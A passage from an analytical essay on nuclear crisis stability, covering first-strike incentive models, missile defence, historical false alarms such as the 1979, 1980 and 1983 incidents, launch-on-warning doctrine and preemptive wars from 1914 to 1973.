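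Few of the leaders on those paths are calculating an advantage. One decides that striking first offers the only chance of survival, however small. Another wants to be sure of destroying the enemy and fears that a later order won't get through. A third thinks the final escalation has begun. Davis concluded that desperate leaders would feel a compulsion to strike more than an incentive. They might also judge their options unevenly, rejecting one because of its worst case and choosing another because of its best case.

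To study such reasoning, Davis and his colleagues wrote computer models of national leaders, called Sams for the Americans and Ivans for the Soviets. Each had its own temperament, goals and picture of the opponent, and followed if–then rules. Under one sample rule, if Soviet nuclear forces disperse, the American leader concludes that warning of an attack is high. On Kent's index, the same dispersal improves stability, because dispersed missiles are harder to destroy. Dispersal lowers the Americans' gain from striking first, but it may also raise their estimate of the chance that the Soviets are about to strike. American bomber flights alarmed Moscow in a similar way in 1958. Kent advised dispersing forces early in a crisis. He thought it better still to have forces that are hard to destroy every day, so that nobody has to move them at a tense moment.

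Davis also looked at war plans. A plan that requires the military to destroy the enemy's leaders and command posts will probably work better as a first strike than as retaliation, which gives commanders a reason to go first. He recommended reminding leaders that no plan could ensure the country's survival in a general nuclear war. A leader who understands that the country would be lost whether it struck first or second has much less reason to hurry.

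Nobody can test a Sam or an Ivan against real nuclear wars, and Davis did not claim to predict what a president would do. He meant the models to expose assumptions so that people could argue about them. He left out cases where computers control nuclear weapons, although he knew that some proposed missile defences might need automated control to react in time.

He defined stability as the probability that nobody carries out a first strike over a long period, such as a century. This definition also accounts for the number of crises, which an index for a single crisis leaves out. If each serious crisis carried a 1 per cent risk of a first strike, 50 independent crises would carry a combined risk of about 40 per cent. Avoiding crises would then matter as much as managing them well.

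### When a first-strike advantage does no harm

Kent's index gives the likelihood of enemy attack at which a government should strike first, but it doesn't explain how the government would estimate that likelihood. Game theorists worked on this problem because each side's chance of attacking depends on what it expects the other to do. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) counted about three dozen quantitative papers on whether space-based missile defences would increase the temptation to strike. O'Neill wrote that many of them addressed a problem in game theory without using the right technique, and that their models contained "fatal inconsistencies".

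O'Neill (1987) had proposed his own measure of crisis instability in *A Measure for Crisis Instability with an Application to Space-Based Antimissile Systems*. It treats the decision to attack as a Stag Hunt, a game that ranks the outcomes as Schelling's first game did, so that peace and war are each stable if both sides expect them. Governments do sometimes seem to end up at the bad stable outcome, though many game theorists had dismissed the Stag Hunt as trivial because the other one is ideal for everybody. A measure of temptation also has to use the sizes of the gains and losses, because the ranking of outcomes is the same whether surprise brings a huge advantage or a tiny one. O'Neill listed criteria that any such measure should satisfy and derived his formula from axioms, a fuller justification than Kent gave for multiplying two ratios.

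Other analysts questioned whether the size of the advantage deserved so much attention. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) set out general conditions under which a crisis game is completely stable, meaning that the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, even though striking first brings an advantage.

In a simple hypothetical game, A could be able to destroy 96 of B's 100 missiles and still have no reason to do so. A and B take turns deciding whether to attack, for a fixed number of turns, and each knows everything relevant about the other. Both would rather settle the crisis, even on bad terms, than strike first, and both would rather strike first than be struck. The side with the last turn waits because its enemy will have no further chance to attack. The side with the turn before foresees this and waits too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier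 turn.

In this example, B can no longer be sure that waiting is safe if it doesn't know whether A will get another turn. The reasoning also fails if A suspects that B wants a war, or if one side would find losing the crisis worse than a nuclear exchange, because that side might attack on the last turn. O'Neill notes that Powell's model assumes complete information, which real governments never have. The result is therefore poor evidence that any particular crisis is safe, but better evidence that a first-strike advantage is not enough by itself to cause a war.

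Powell first proved his result for two nuclear superpowers, then extended it to more. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) shows that with M powers, a crisis is completely stable if a government would need to believe that war is more than (M − 1)/M likely before striking first. This threshold is two-thirds for three powers and eight-ninths for nine, the number of nuclear-armed states today. The countries with submarines in the worked example had a threshold of 0.79, which would be high enough with three or four such powers but not with five. If the threshold is too low, stability is no longer guaranteed, but war doesn't necessarily follow.

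Analysts also extended Kent's approach to cover more than two countries. *First-Strike Stability in a Multipolar World* (1995) measured the incentives of all the major nuclear powers in every possible coalition. But a state without nuclear weapons can also affect the calculation. Pollack points to South Korea, which wants conventional missiles that could destroy North Korea's nuclear missiles before launch. If American leaders thought South Korea was about to try this, they might attack North Korea first in the hope of doing it better.

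### Missile defence

In March 1983 Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear missiles obsolete, and supporters argued that such defences would also make crises more stable. Kent examined this claim with Randall DeValk, another RAND colleague. They measured a defence by the number of warheads it could stop. A country has "assured survival" if it can stop everything the enemy has. It has "conditional survival" if it can stop retaliation from an enemy it has already struck but not a full first strike, so it is safe only if it attacks first.

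In one of their examples, each superpower can stop 3,800 warheads, but only the Soviet Union can protect itself by striking first. The United States has 2,000 warheads on land-based missiles and 3,000 on submarines at sea. If the Soviet Union sends 5,000 warheads against American silos, 1,200 get through. That leaves the United States with 800 land-based warheads and the 3,000 at sea, and Soviet defences can stop all 3,800. If the United States strikes first, Soviet defences stop all 1,500 warheads it aims at Soviet silos. The Soviet Union then retaliates with 7,000, and 3,200 reach the United States.

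The index was high when neither side had defences and when both had very strong ones. It fell in between, where the United States could stop about 4,000 to 6,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 2,000 to 5,000. Kent called this region a "sinkhole", and two countries would have to go around it to reach a safer world. When Kent showed this chart to a senior official in Reagan's missile defence programme, the official said "This is where we want to be" and pointed near the bottom of the sinkhole.

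Using a separate measure, O'Neill similarly found that defences tend to harm stability unless they are very large and the side that strikes first has no special advantage in attacking the other's defences. This agreement strengthens the finding because the two measures use different mathematics. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, allowed that a small defence might stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without upsetting the balance. The first phase of the planned American system seemed to exceed that level. They also thought that bombers, which missile defences could not stop, would be critical to any safe transition.

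The argument became topical again in January 2025, when President Trump ordered plans for a nationwide missile defence that would include interceptors in space. The programme, later named Golden Dome, matters most for countries with smaller arsenals than Russia's. Suppose B has 300 warheads and A can intercept 60. If B strikes first, 240 get through. If A strikes first and destroys 250 of B's warheads on the ground, B has 50 left and A's defence can stop them all. The interceptors could therefore complete a first strike by A, though they would make little difference in a war that B started. Even if A intends them only as protection, B has good reason to worry and will probably want more warheads or better places to hide them.

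A defence against one country can also alarm another. Pollack notes that to stop a single North Korean missile, the United States would launch four or five interceptors from Alaska or California toward Russian airspace. Russian radars would presumably detect them.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired in February 2026. Kent's main point was that where a country puts its warheads matters more than how many it has, so a simple count of those added since then would leave out the more important factor.

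Under the treaty the United States kept about 400 silo-based Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each. Russia would need 800 warheads to attack them at two per silo. If the probability of a kill were again 0.8, the attack would destroy about 384 American warheads, fewer than half as many as Russia used. The Minuteman III once carried three warheads. If the United States restored all three to each missile, the same 800 Russian warheads would destroy about 1,150, even though the silos would be no easier to hit. Adding the same number of warheads to submarines at sea would strengthen retaliation without offering Russia a better target, although Russia might still see them as preparation for a first strike.

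### Finding the hidden missiles

All these calculations rely on some missiles staying hidden. Trinkunas and Lin worry that AI-assisted surveillance could expose mobile launchers and submarines, which would affect the figure that raises the index most. If A's sensors had a 0.9 probability of locating each of B's 100 mobile missiles, and A could destroy 80 per cent of those it located, about 28 would survive. Without such tracking, nearly all might survive.

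An average can badly mislead an attacker, however. Suppose B has five submarines at sea, and A has a 0.9 probability of finding and sinking each one. If the searches are independent, A has a 59 per cent chance of sinking all five, and the chance that all five escape is 1 in 100,000. But the searches might all use the same AI model, so that a trick that hides one submarine hides them all. A would then have a 90 per cent chance of sinking all five and a 10 per cent chance of sinking none. The average number sunk is 4.5 in both cases. A reckless leader might find the second gamble more attractive, while a cautious one would see a one-in-ten chance of facing all five submarines.

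B has no good way to find out which of these situations it is in. Analysts can count silos in satellite images, and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but neither method can detect an improvement in tracking software. B might therefore believe it is vulnerable when it is safe. Its leaders would then act on a mistaken estimate of the threshold, perhaps by dispersing their forces earlier or preparing to launch on warning.

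## Could a false alarm have started a nuclear war?

Kent's index is based on the missiles that would survive an attack, and it assumes that someone would be left to order their launch. Around 1980 several American analysts began to doubt that assumption. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, argued that fewer than 100 well-aimed warheads could leave the United States unable to direct its nuclear forces, even with thousands of weapons intact. Paul Bracken of Yale and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, also turned from counting weapons to studying command systems, meaning the sensors, computers, headquarters and radio links through which a government learns of an attack and responds.

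Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), who investigated the American warning system, shared part of this worry. They wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that missiles from Soviet submarines could destroy many of the country's ground sensors and command posts. The United States would then depend mostly on aircraft that had taken off in time.

A government that expects to lose its headquarters has a reason to launch on warning even if its missiles would survive an attack, because the people who can order their use may not survive. It could instead let lower commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, but then more people could start a war by mistake.

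Bracken worried that each side's alerts would trigger the other's, since each superpower's sensors monitored the other's forces. After two false alarms in June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), one official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

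### From detection to impact

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A West Coast radar had detected what looked like a submarine-launched missile heading for a point 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In his memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) wrote that it was chilling to wonder "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact passed. The radar had picked up part of a rocket falling out of orbit.

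Warning time depended on the weapon and on which sensor detected it first. The National Security Archive gives these figures for American systems of the 1960s and 1970s.

| Sensor | What it detected | Warning before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | heat from missile launches | 25–30 minutes |
| Northern radars | intercontinental missiles in flight | about 15 minutes |
| Coastal radars | missiles from nearby submarines | 3–7 minutes |

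Satellites and radars detect different things, so a single natural event is unlikely to fool both. Officers at four command posts compared the two kinds of evidence in a series of conference calls. Duty officers held the first call, more senior people joined for a "threat assessment conference", and the president would have joined for a "missile attack conference".

These steps could use up most of an intercontinental missile's 30-minute flight. If officers wait for the northern radars, 15 minutes remain. If they then take six minutes to judge the evidence, about as long as the Pentagon said they took in November 1979, nine minutes remain. Brzezinski understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, which would leave two to six minutes to send the order and get the missiles out of their silos. Acting on the satellites alone would gain ten minutes or more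 but give up the second check. A missile from a nearby submarine might land before the president had joined the call.

The Soviet Union had less warning. Its radars gave at most about 15 minutes, and it added satellites in the hope of extending this to perhaps 30, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). But Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the satellites could provide independent evidence of an attack but did not give leaders more time to decide, because the country had no radars far enough forward to confirm an attack early.

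### Two American alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

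A simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a report to Carter, which Odom passed to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that within a minute, officers had noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles either, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 approaching. Officers rejected the alarm in less than six minutes.

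NORAD had been testing software on its operational computer because it had asked for a separate test system and been refused the money, though newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

It is also unclear how long people believed the alarm. NORAD officers told Senator Hart they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. But the National Security Archive, in a later release of documents, reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. That is hard to reconcile with the six minutes given by Brown, who was writing to reassure a president.

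The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may include details from another alarm, on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the 1979 alarm, but the time of the call fits the 1980 alarm better, since that one began at 2:26 a.m. and Odom listened in on the conference call.

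The June alarm came from a failed 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes how the alert unfolded. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's own screens showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes.

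Officers had good reasons for doubt throughout. The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers changed without any pattern, and different command posts had different counts. Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault to find its source. New software meant to catch the error did not work, so SAC's crews started their engines again.

Engineers blamed the chip, although Brown later told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Brown wrote in his first memo that the alarms had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was very serious. But in a memo a week later suggesting answers for the press, he wrote that human safeguards left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

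### Two alarms in Moscow

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that ran the Soviet warning satellites. A computer reported a missile launch from an air base in Montana, then four more. Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarm. The Sun, the satellite and the missile field had lined up, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight towards the satellite. Soviet designers had picked a shallow viewing angle to reduce stray sunlight, but near the equinox that angle could increase it. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult light.

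Petrov had about ten minutes, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He knew the system was new and unreliable, and he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellite's visual picture showed no launches. He reported a false alarm.

Many people have called him the man who saved the world. Podvig, who has studied Soviet nuclear forces for decades, thinks this exaggerates the danger. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where several other centres would have assessed it. Even if the General Staff had believed it, they would at most have obtained a "preliminary command" from the country's leaders, which would have connected the communication channels for a launch order but would not have launched anything. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

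The Soviet Union could wait because it needed only a small share of its missiles to survive an attack. In one document, its planners assumed that only about 15 per cent of their mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Podvig's case is persuasive, though it relies on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents about the accidents are public. Even on Podvig's account, Petrov played an important role. Chatham House suggests that his report helped to prevent a preliminary command. Podvig writes that the threshold for issuing one was "not prohibitively high", since the command was not an order to fire. Issuing it would have removed a barrier to launch when Soviet leaders feared an American attack, even if war was still several decisions away.

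On 25 January 1995 Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much bigger than earlier rockets from the same site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres. A Russian warning radar detected it, and the system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators.

A real missile would have left Russian leaders at most about 15 minutes after the radar's first report, and less if a submarine had fired it nearby. This was a single rocket heading toward the North Pole. Accounts differ on how far up the chain of command the alarm went. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for authorising a launch, to talk to his military chiefs. Podvig found no disinterested source who confirmed this, and found some evidence that aides showed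 Yeltsin how the suitcase worked only after the event. Nobody claims that Yeltsin issued a preliminary command.

### Did the safeguards work?

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow published a theory that would explain why such alarms keep happening. He argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot follow, and tight coupling makes one step follow another so quickly that people have little chance to interrupt. Such accidents may be rare, but improving the parts one at a time cannot eliminate them. New safety devices may even add to the danger, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

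The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The June 1980 alarms fit it well. NORAD constantly sent test messages to make the system safer, and those messages carried the false attack. The second alarm came from an attempt to explain the first. Keeping tests off the live computer, the obvious remedy after November 1979, would not have stopped a broken chip from causing the 1980 alarms.

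Sagan also thought that organisations have reasons not to learn. Blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape is more comfortable than blaming the system's design. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that he found the complacency about them disturbing.

Hart and Goldwater drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the events of June 1980. In their view, the system as a whole had worked because people had corrected the machines' mistake. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have meant a threat to North America. They went on to hold four threat assessment conferences but no missile attack conference. NORAD and SAC also showed signs of learning. NORAD sent up fighters in November 1979 but not in June 1980, and SAC afterwards told its duty officers that, under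 most conditions, they should check the sensors before alerting crews. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

Soviet officers showed similar judgement in the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the mistake. That is reassuring, but a force that ignores false orders may also ignore real ones. Brown was likewise determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one. Schelling's model of warning systems includes this trade-off between acting on a false alarm and ignoring a real one.

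If the safeguards are sound, equipment will go on failing, but officers will catch the errors early and get better at catching them. If Perrow and Sagan are right, each repair will leave other faults in the system, and sooner or later several will occur together in a way that the checks don't catch.

The absence of a nuclear war does little to decide between them. Suppose a country has had 20 serious false alarms. If each had a 1-in-50 chance of leading to a launch, there would be a 67 per cent chance that none did. If the risk was 1 in 5,000, that chance would be 99.6 per cent. A clean record is likely either way, although the first risk is a hundred times the second. Bennett likewise argues that close calls are too few for ordinary statistics to give a good estimate.

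The safeguards that kept these alarms from escalating might not work in a crisis. Officers dismissed the alarms partly because an attack seemed so unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm on a night without one. If the chance of an attack tonight is one in a million, an alarm raises it to only about one in a thousand. In a severe crisis, officers might put the chance at 1 in 100 before any alarm, and the same alarm would raise their estimate to 91 per cent.

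If a second, independent sensor of the same quality detected nothing, the estimate would fall back to about 9 per cent. This is why it was so valuable that American officers could check their screens against satellites and radars. But 9 per cent is still frightening, and the check works only if one fault cannot affect both sensors.

Sagan worried that a false alarm might arrive during a training launch, when the sensors really would be showing missiles. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. One missile's possible path included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that officers needed five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Soviet territory. The chip failed eleven weeks later. Human judgement worked in the cases on record, but in most of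 them the conditions were unusually good.

### Fear of waiting and loss of control

A false alarm can lead to war even if neither side would gain by striking first. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald therefore classify nuclear crises by two separate features: the incentive to use nuclear weapons first and leaders' ability to control escalation.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders may lose control |
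|---|---|---|
| **Weak incentive to go first** | "Stability-instability": India and China at Doklam, 2017 | "Brinkmanship": Cuba, 1962 |
| **Strong incentive to go first** | "Staircase": India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | "Firestorm": a possible crisis between the United States and North Korea |

In a staircase crisis, leaders might use nuclear weapons, but each escalation would be deliberate. A brinkmanship crisis is dangerous because events might escalate beyond the control of leaders who don't want to go further. A firestorm crisis combines both dangers. A stability-instability crisis has little of either, so governments may feel freer to fight with conventional weapons.

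Control depends partly on whether leaders have firm authority over their weapons and a reliable way to talk to the enemy. Each side also needs to know which acts the other would answer with nuclear weapons. Control is weaker where conventional attacks might hit nuclear forces. Bell and Macdonald's "incentive to go first" is broader than a first-strike advantage, because it includes threats to use nuclear weapons first to bargain or to make up for a weak army.

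Kent's index measures part of the incentive to strike first, while Bracken and Sagan mainly studied malfunctions and unauthorised acts. Moving missiles to submarines would make a crisis safer when each side fears the other will strike first, but it would do much less about a faulty computer or a commander acting without orders. *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein, 2025) treats organisational malfunction during the Cuban crisis as a possible cause of inadvertent nuclear war, in addition to the choices of Kennedy and Khrushchev, because people at many levels of both militaries could affect events.

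The two features can also affect each other. A government that fears an attack on its headquarters may let field commanders decide when to fire, so one side's strong incentive to strike first can weaken the other side's control. Bell and Macdonald accept this but keep the features separate, because leaders can have strong reasons to strike first and still be in full control. The distinction matters for launch on warning, which weakens both the enemy's incentive to strike first and the leaders' control over their own weapons.

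### Launch on warning today

Russia's published doctrine now allows launch on warning. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking it or its allies. In November 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly intended to make an attacker uncertain. Soviet planners' reasons for waiting for explosions have not changed, so he expects the basic procedure to be much the same.

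The United States can also launch before an attack lands. American war plans have included the option since the late 1970s, and Blair argued that it weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was under way or had already happened. The Biden administration wrote in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it kept this ability but did not rely on it, because enough American forces could survive a first strike.

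China is moving toward launch on warning. For decades it kept a small force, stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after an attack. It has since built early-warning satellites and radars and about 300 new missile silos. The Pentagon's 2025 report on China's forces described continued progress toward an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which amounts to launch on warning. That posture makes sense for silos because China cannot hide them.

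China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and a launch in response to a real attack could be consistent with that promise. But after a false alarm, its leaders might break the promise while believing they were keeping it. Outsiders do not know how many Chinese missiles are ready to launch at short notice or what evidence Chinese commanders would require before launching them. American and Soviet officers learned to distrust their sensors through years of false alarms, while Chinese officers have had less time to learn how their newer sensors fail.

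## Do first-strike pressures also cause conventional wars?

No government has launched nuclear weapons out of fear of an enemy's first strike, so the evidence on whether such fear starts wars has to come from conventional wars. Schelling and his colleagues were thinking mostly of the summer of 1914, when, as they understood it, railway timetables and rigid war plans forced Europe into a war that no government wanted.

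The political scientist Robert Jervis built a general theory on this idea in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis thought it was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when neighbours could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so it alarms few people. A tank division can hold a border or cross it, so neighbours have to guess what its owner intends. If attack also has the advantage, even a state that only wants to be safe will buy forces suited to attacking. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, ranked Jervis's article among the most influential articles on international relations of the previous 25 years.

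Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that the gain from moving first depends on how secretly a state can prepare, how far a head start shifts the balance of forces, and how much territory that shift allows the state to take or hold. If any of these is zero, moving first brings no advantage.

Suppose states A and B each have ten army corps and can add one a day by calling up reservists. If A starts three days before B, it will have 13 corps against B's 10, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. If an attacker can break through at 1.2 to 1, those three days could decide the war. If an attacker needs 3 to 1, B can spend the three days negotiating and still hold its line.

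### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and a month later Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Russia supported Serbia and had an alliance with France, while Germany backed Austria-Hungary. The continental armies could multiply their strength in about two weeks by calling up reservists. Germany expected to fight on two fronts and planned to defeat France before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready. Each day that Russia prepared without a German response left Germany less time to do this.

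Generals believed that delays of days or even hours mattered. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told his cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day of delay. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria to mobilise on 30 July because every hour of delay made the situation worse. French and Russian leaders also feared that Germany could mobilise in secret, and Russia tried to do so itself. The attempt failed when the German ambassador walked into the Russian foreign ministry with one of the red posters calling up the reserves.

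Van Evera estimates that a government could have gained a lead of two to four days at most, since its enemies noticed most secret measures within 18 hours and took another day or two to respond. By Joffre's reckoning, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory if Germany had gained such a lead. German mobilisation led straight to an attack because Germany's plan required its troops to seize the Belgian railway junction of Liège before the Belgians could prepare the city's defences or blow up its bridges and tunnels.

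These fears made sense only if attackers had the advantage. By 1914 machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given it to defenders, but many officers believed attackers still had it. Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, calculated that if 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and each fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fired ten times as fast, the difference would be 10,000, so he concluded that better guns helped the attacker. But the attackers would still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and Foch had left out the defenders' trenches. Van Evera judges the war "in some modest measure preemptive".

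The historian Barbara Tuchman went further, writing that the heads of state tried to back away but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward". Another historian, Marc Trachtenberg, disputes this in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017). He argues that Russian leaders hid their early preparations because they knew these might provoke Germany, and that they accepted the danger because they had decided to stand by Serbia.

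Trachtenberg also points out that military pressure helped start the diplomacy it later cut short. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. At three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. Russia ordered general mobilisation that evening. Trachtenberg thinks it is largely correct that this order ended talks that might have succeeded, but the talks might not have begun without the risk of war.

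Other scholars doubt that Germany wanted a settlement. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, argues that German leaders preferred a European war while they could still win one, so the order of mobilisation is a distraction. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, writes that German leaders provoked the war to dominate Europe and expected it to be long and bloody, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. The encyclopedia entry *July Crisis 1914*, from 1914-1918-online, finds no desire for mediation in Berlin or Vienna, though Bethmann's demand suggests that he at least wavered.

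If Copeland and Lieber are right, Germany fought a war of aggression or a preventive war, and the timetables mattered much less than Tuchman thought. But fear of being late still affected France and Russia. Copeland himself writes that they mobilised because they expected war within days, which is close to the definition of preemption. The evidence that nobody chose the war is poor, but there is better evidence for the narrower claim that fear of losing a few days made governments hurry and hide what they were doing, and left diplomats less than a day to use Bethmann's change of mind.

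### The Six-Day War

In May 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai desert near Israel, expelled the UN peacekeepers there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people from their jobs that the country could not wait indefinitely.

On the morning of 5 June, almost the entire Israeli air force flew low over the sea and the desert to attack Egypt's air bases. The pilots bombed the runways, then destroyed the stranded aircraft, most of which were parked in the open. In about three hours Egypt lost some 300 aircraft, most of its air force. Israel lost fewer than 20 that day. The Israeli army then fought in Sinai with little threat of air attack.

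Israel's own aircraft sat on a handful of bases within a few minutes' flight of Egypt's, so a surprise Egyptian attack could also have done great damage. Israel stood to lose far less by striking first than by being struck, so by Schelling's rule even a moderate fear could justify an attack.

It is less clear how much Israel's leaders feared an imminent attack. Egypt's military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, had planned an air strike for late May, but President Nasser called it off. American intelligence officials did not think Egypt was about to attack and expected Israel to win even if Egypt did. Menachem Begin, a member of the 1967 cabinet who later became prime minister, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove Nasser was about to attack. Israel also wanted to reopen the straits and restore its reputation for hitting back, and its generals warned that Egypt's position was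 getting stronger.

The Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, considers this the one clearly justified preemptive attack. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, describes it as a preemptive strike that opened a preventive war. The second description fits the evidence better. Israel went to war in large part because of the closed straits and the Egyptian build-up. Its exposed air bases explain why it began with a surprise attack, and probably why it did not wait longer.

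Pearl Harbor shows the same difference between how a war starts and why. Japan surprised the American fleet in December 1941, but *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that the two governments had been heading for war for months. The United States had demanded that Japan give up its conquests in China and South-East Asia, and both sides understood that refusal would probably mean war.

### Why preemptive wars are rare

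In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter looked for preemptive wars among the nearly 70 wars between states since 1816. He counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. Only three qualified: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950 and the Six-Day War. Historians dispute at least two of those cases.

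Reiter's explanation was mostly political. A state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and can lose allies and support at home. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israeli leaders knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, and the chief of staff asked to bomb Syria first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if Israel struck first. In the wars that Reiter did count as preemptive, leaders already believed the enemy was so hostile that waiting would gain them little.

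*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classes about 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, or around 23 wars, as preemptive or preventive. This seems to contradict Reiter's figure, but it combines the two types. If Reiter's count is roughly right, almost all of these wars were preventive, meaning that states started them because they feared a rising enemy rather than because they thought an enemy was about to attack.

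One possible reason comes from a model of bargaining. Suppose A and B are disputing territory worth 100, a war would inflict losses worth 20 on each, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 30 from fighting, so both should accept any division that gives each at least 30. If whoever strikes first wins 60 per cent of the time, each can expect 40 from attacking, and the acceptable divisions shrink to those that give each side between 40 and 60. A peaceful division acceptable to both remains possible unless striking first raises the chance of winning above 70 per cent. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a course page, also concludes that first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to cause a war alone, but that smaller ones narrow the room for a deal and so make other causes of war more dangerous. A government that slightly misjudges its enemy's strength is more likely to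 demand too much when the acceptable range is 20 points wide than when it is 40.

Reiter's count also leaves out crises that did not become wars. If, hypothetically, ten crises since 1816 had given both sides a strong first-strike advantage and three had ended in preemptive war, the risk in such a crisis would be 30 per cent, even though preemptive wars made up only 4 per cent of all wars. Nobody has a reliable count of such crises.

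Governments do try to avoid the danger. After 1967, Egypt and the NATO countries built concrete shelters for their aircraft so that nobody could repeat Israel's success so easily. The rarity of preemptive wars is therefore partly a sign that the theory's advice works. It still counts against the stronger claim that a first-strike advantage will usually push frightened governments into war. Meir waited even though an attack was certain and striking first offered a real military advantage.

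### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

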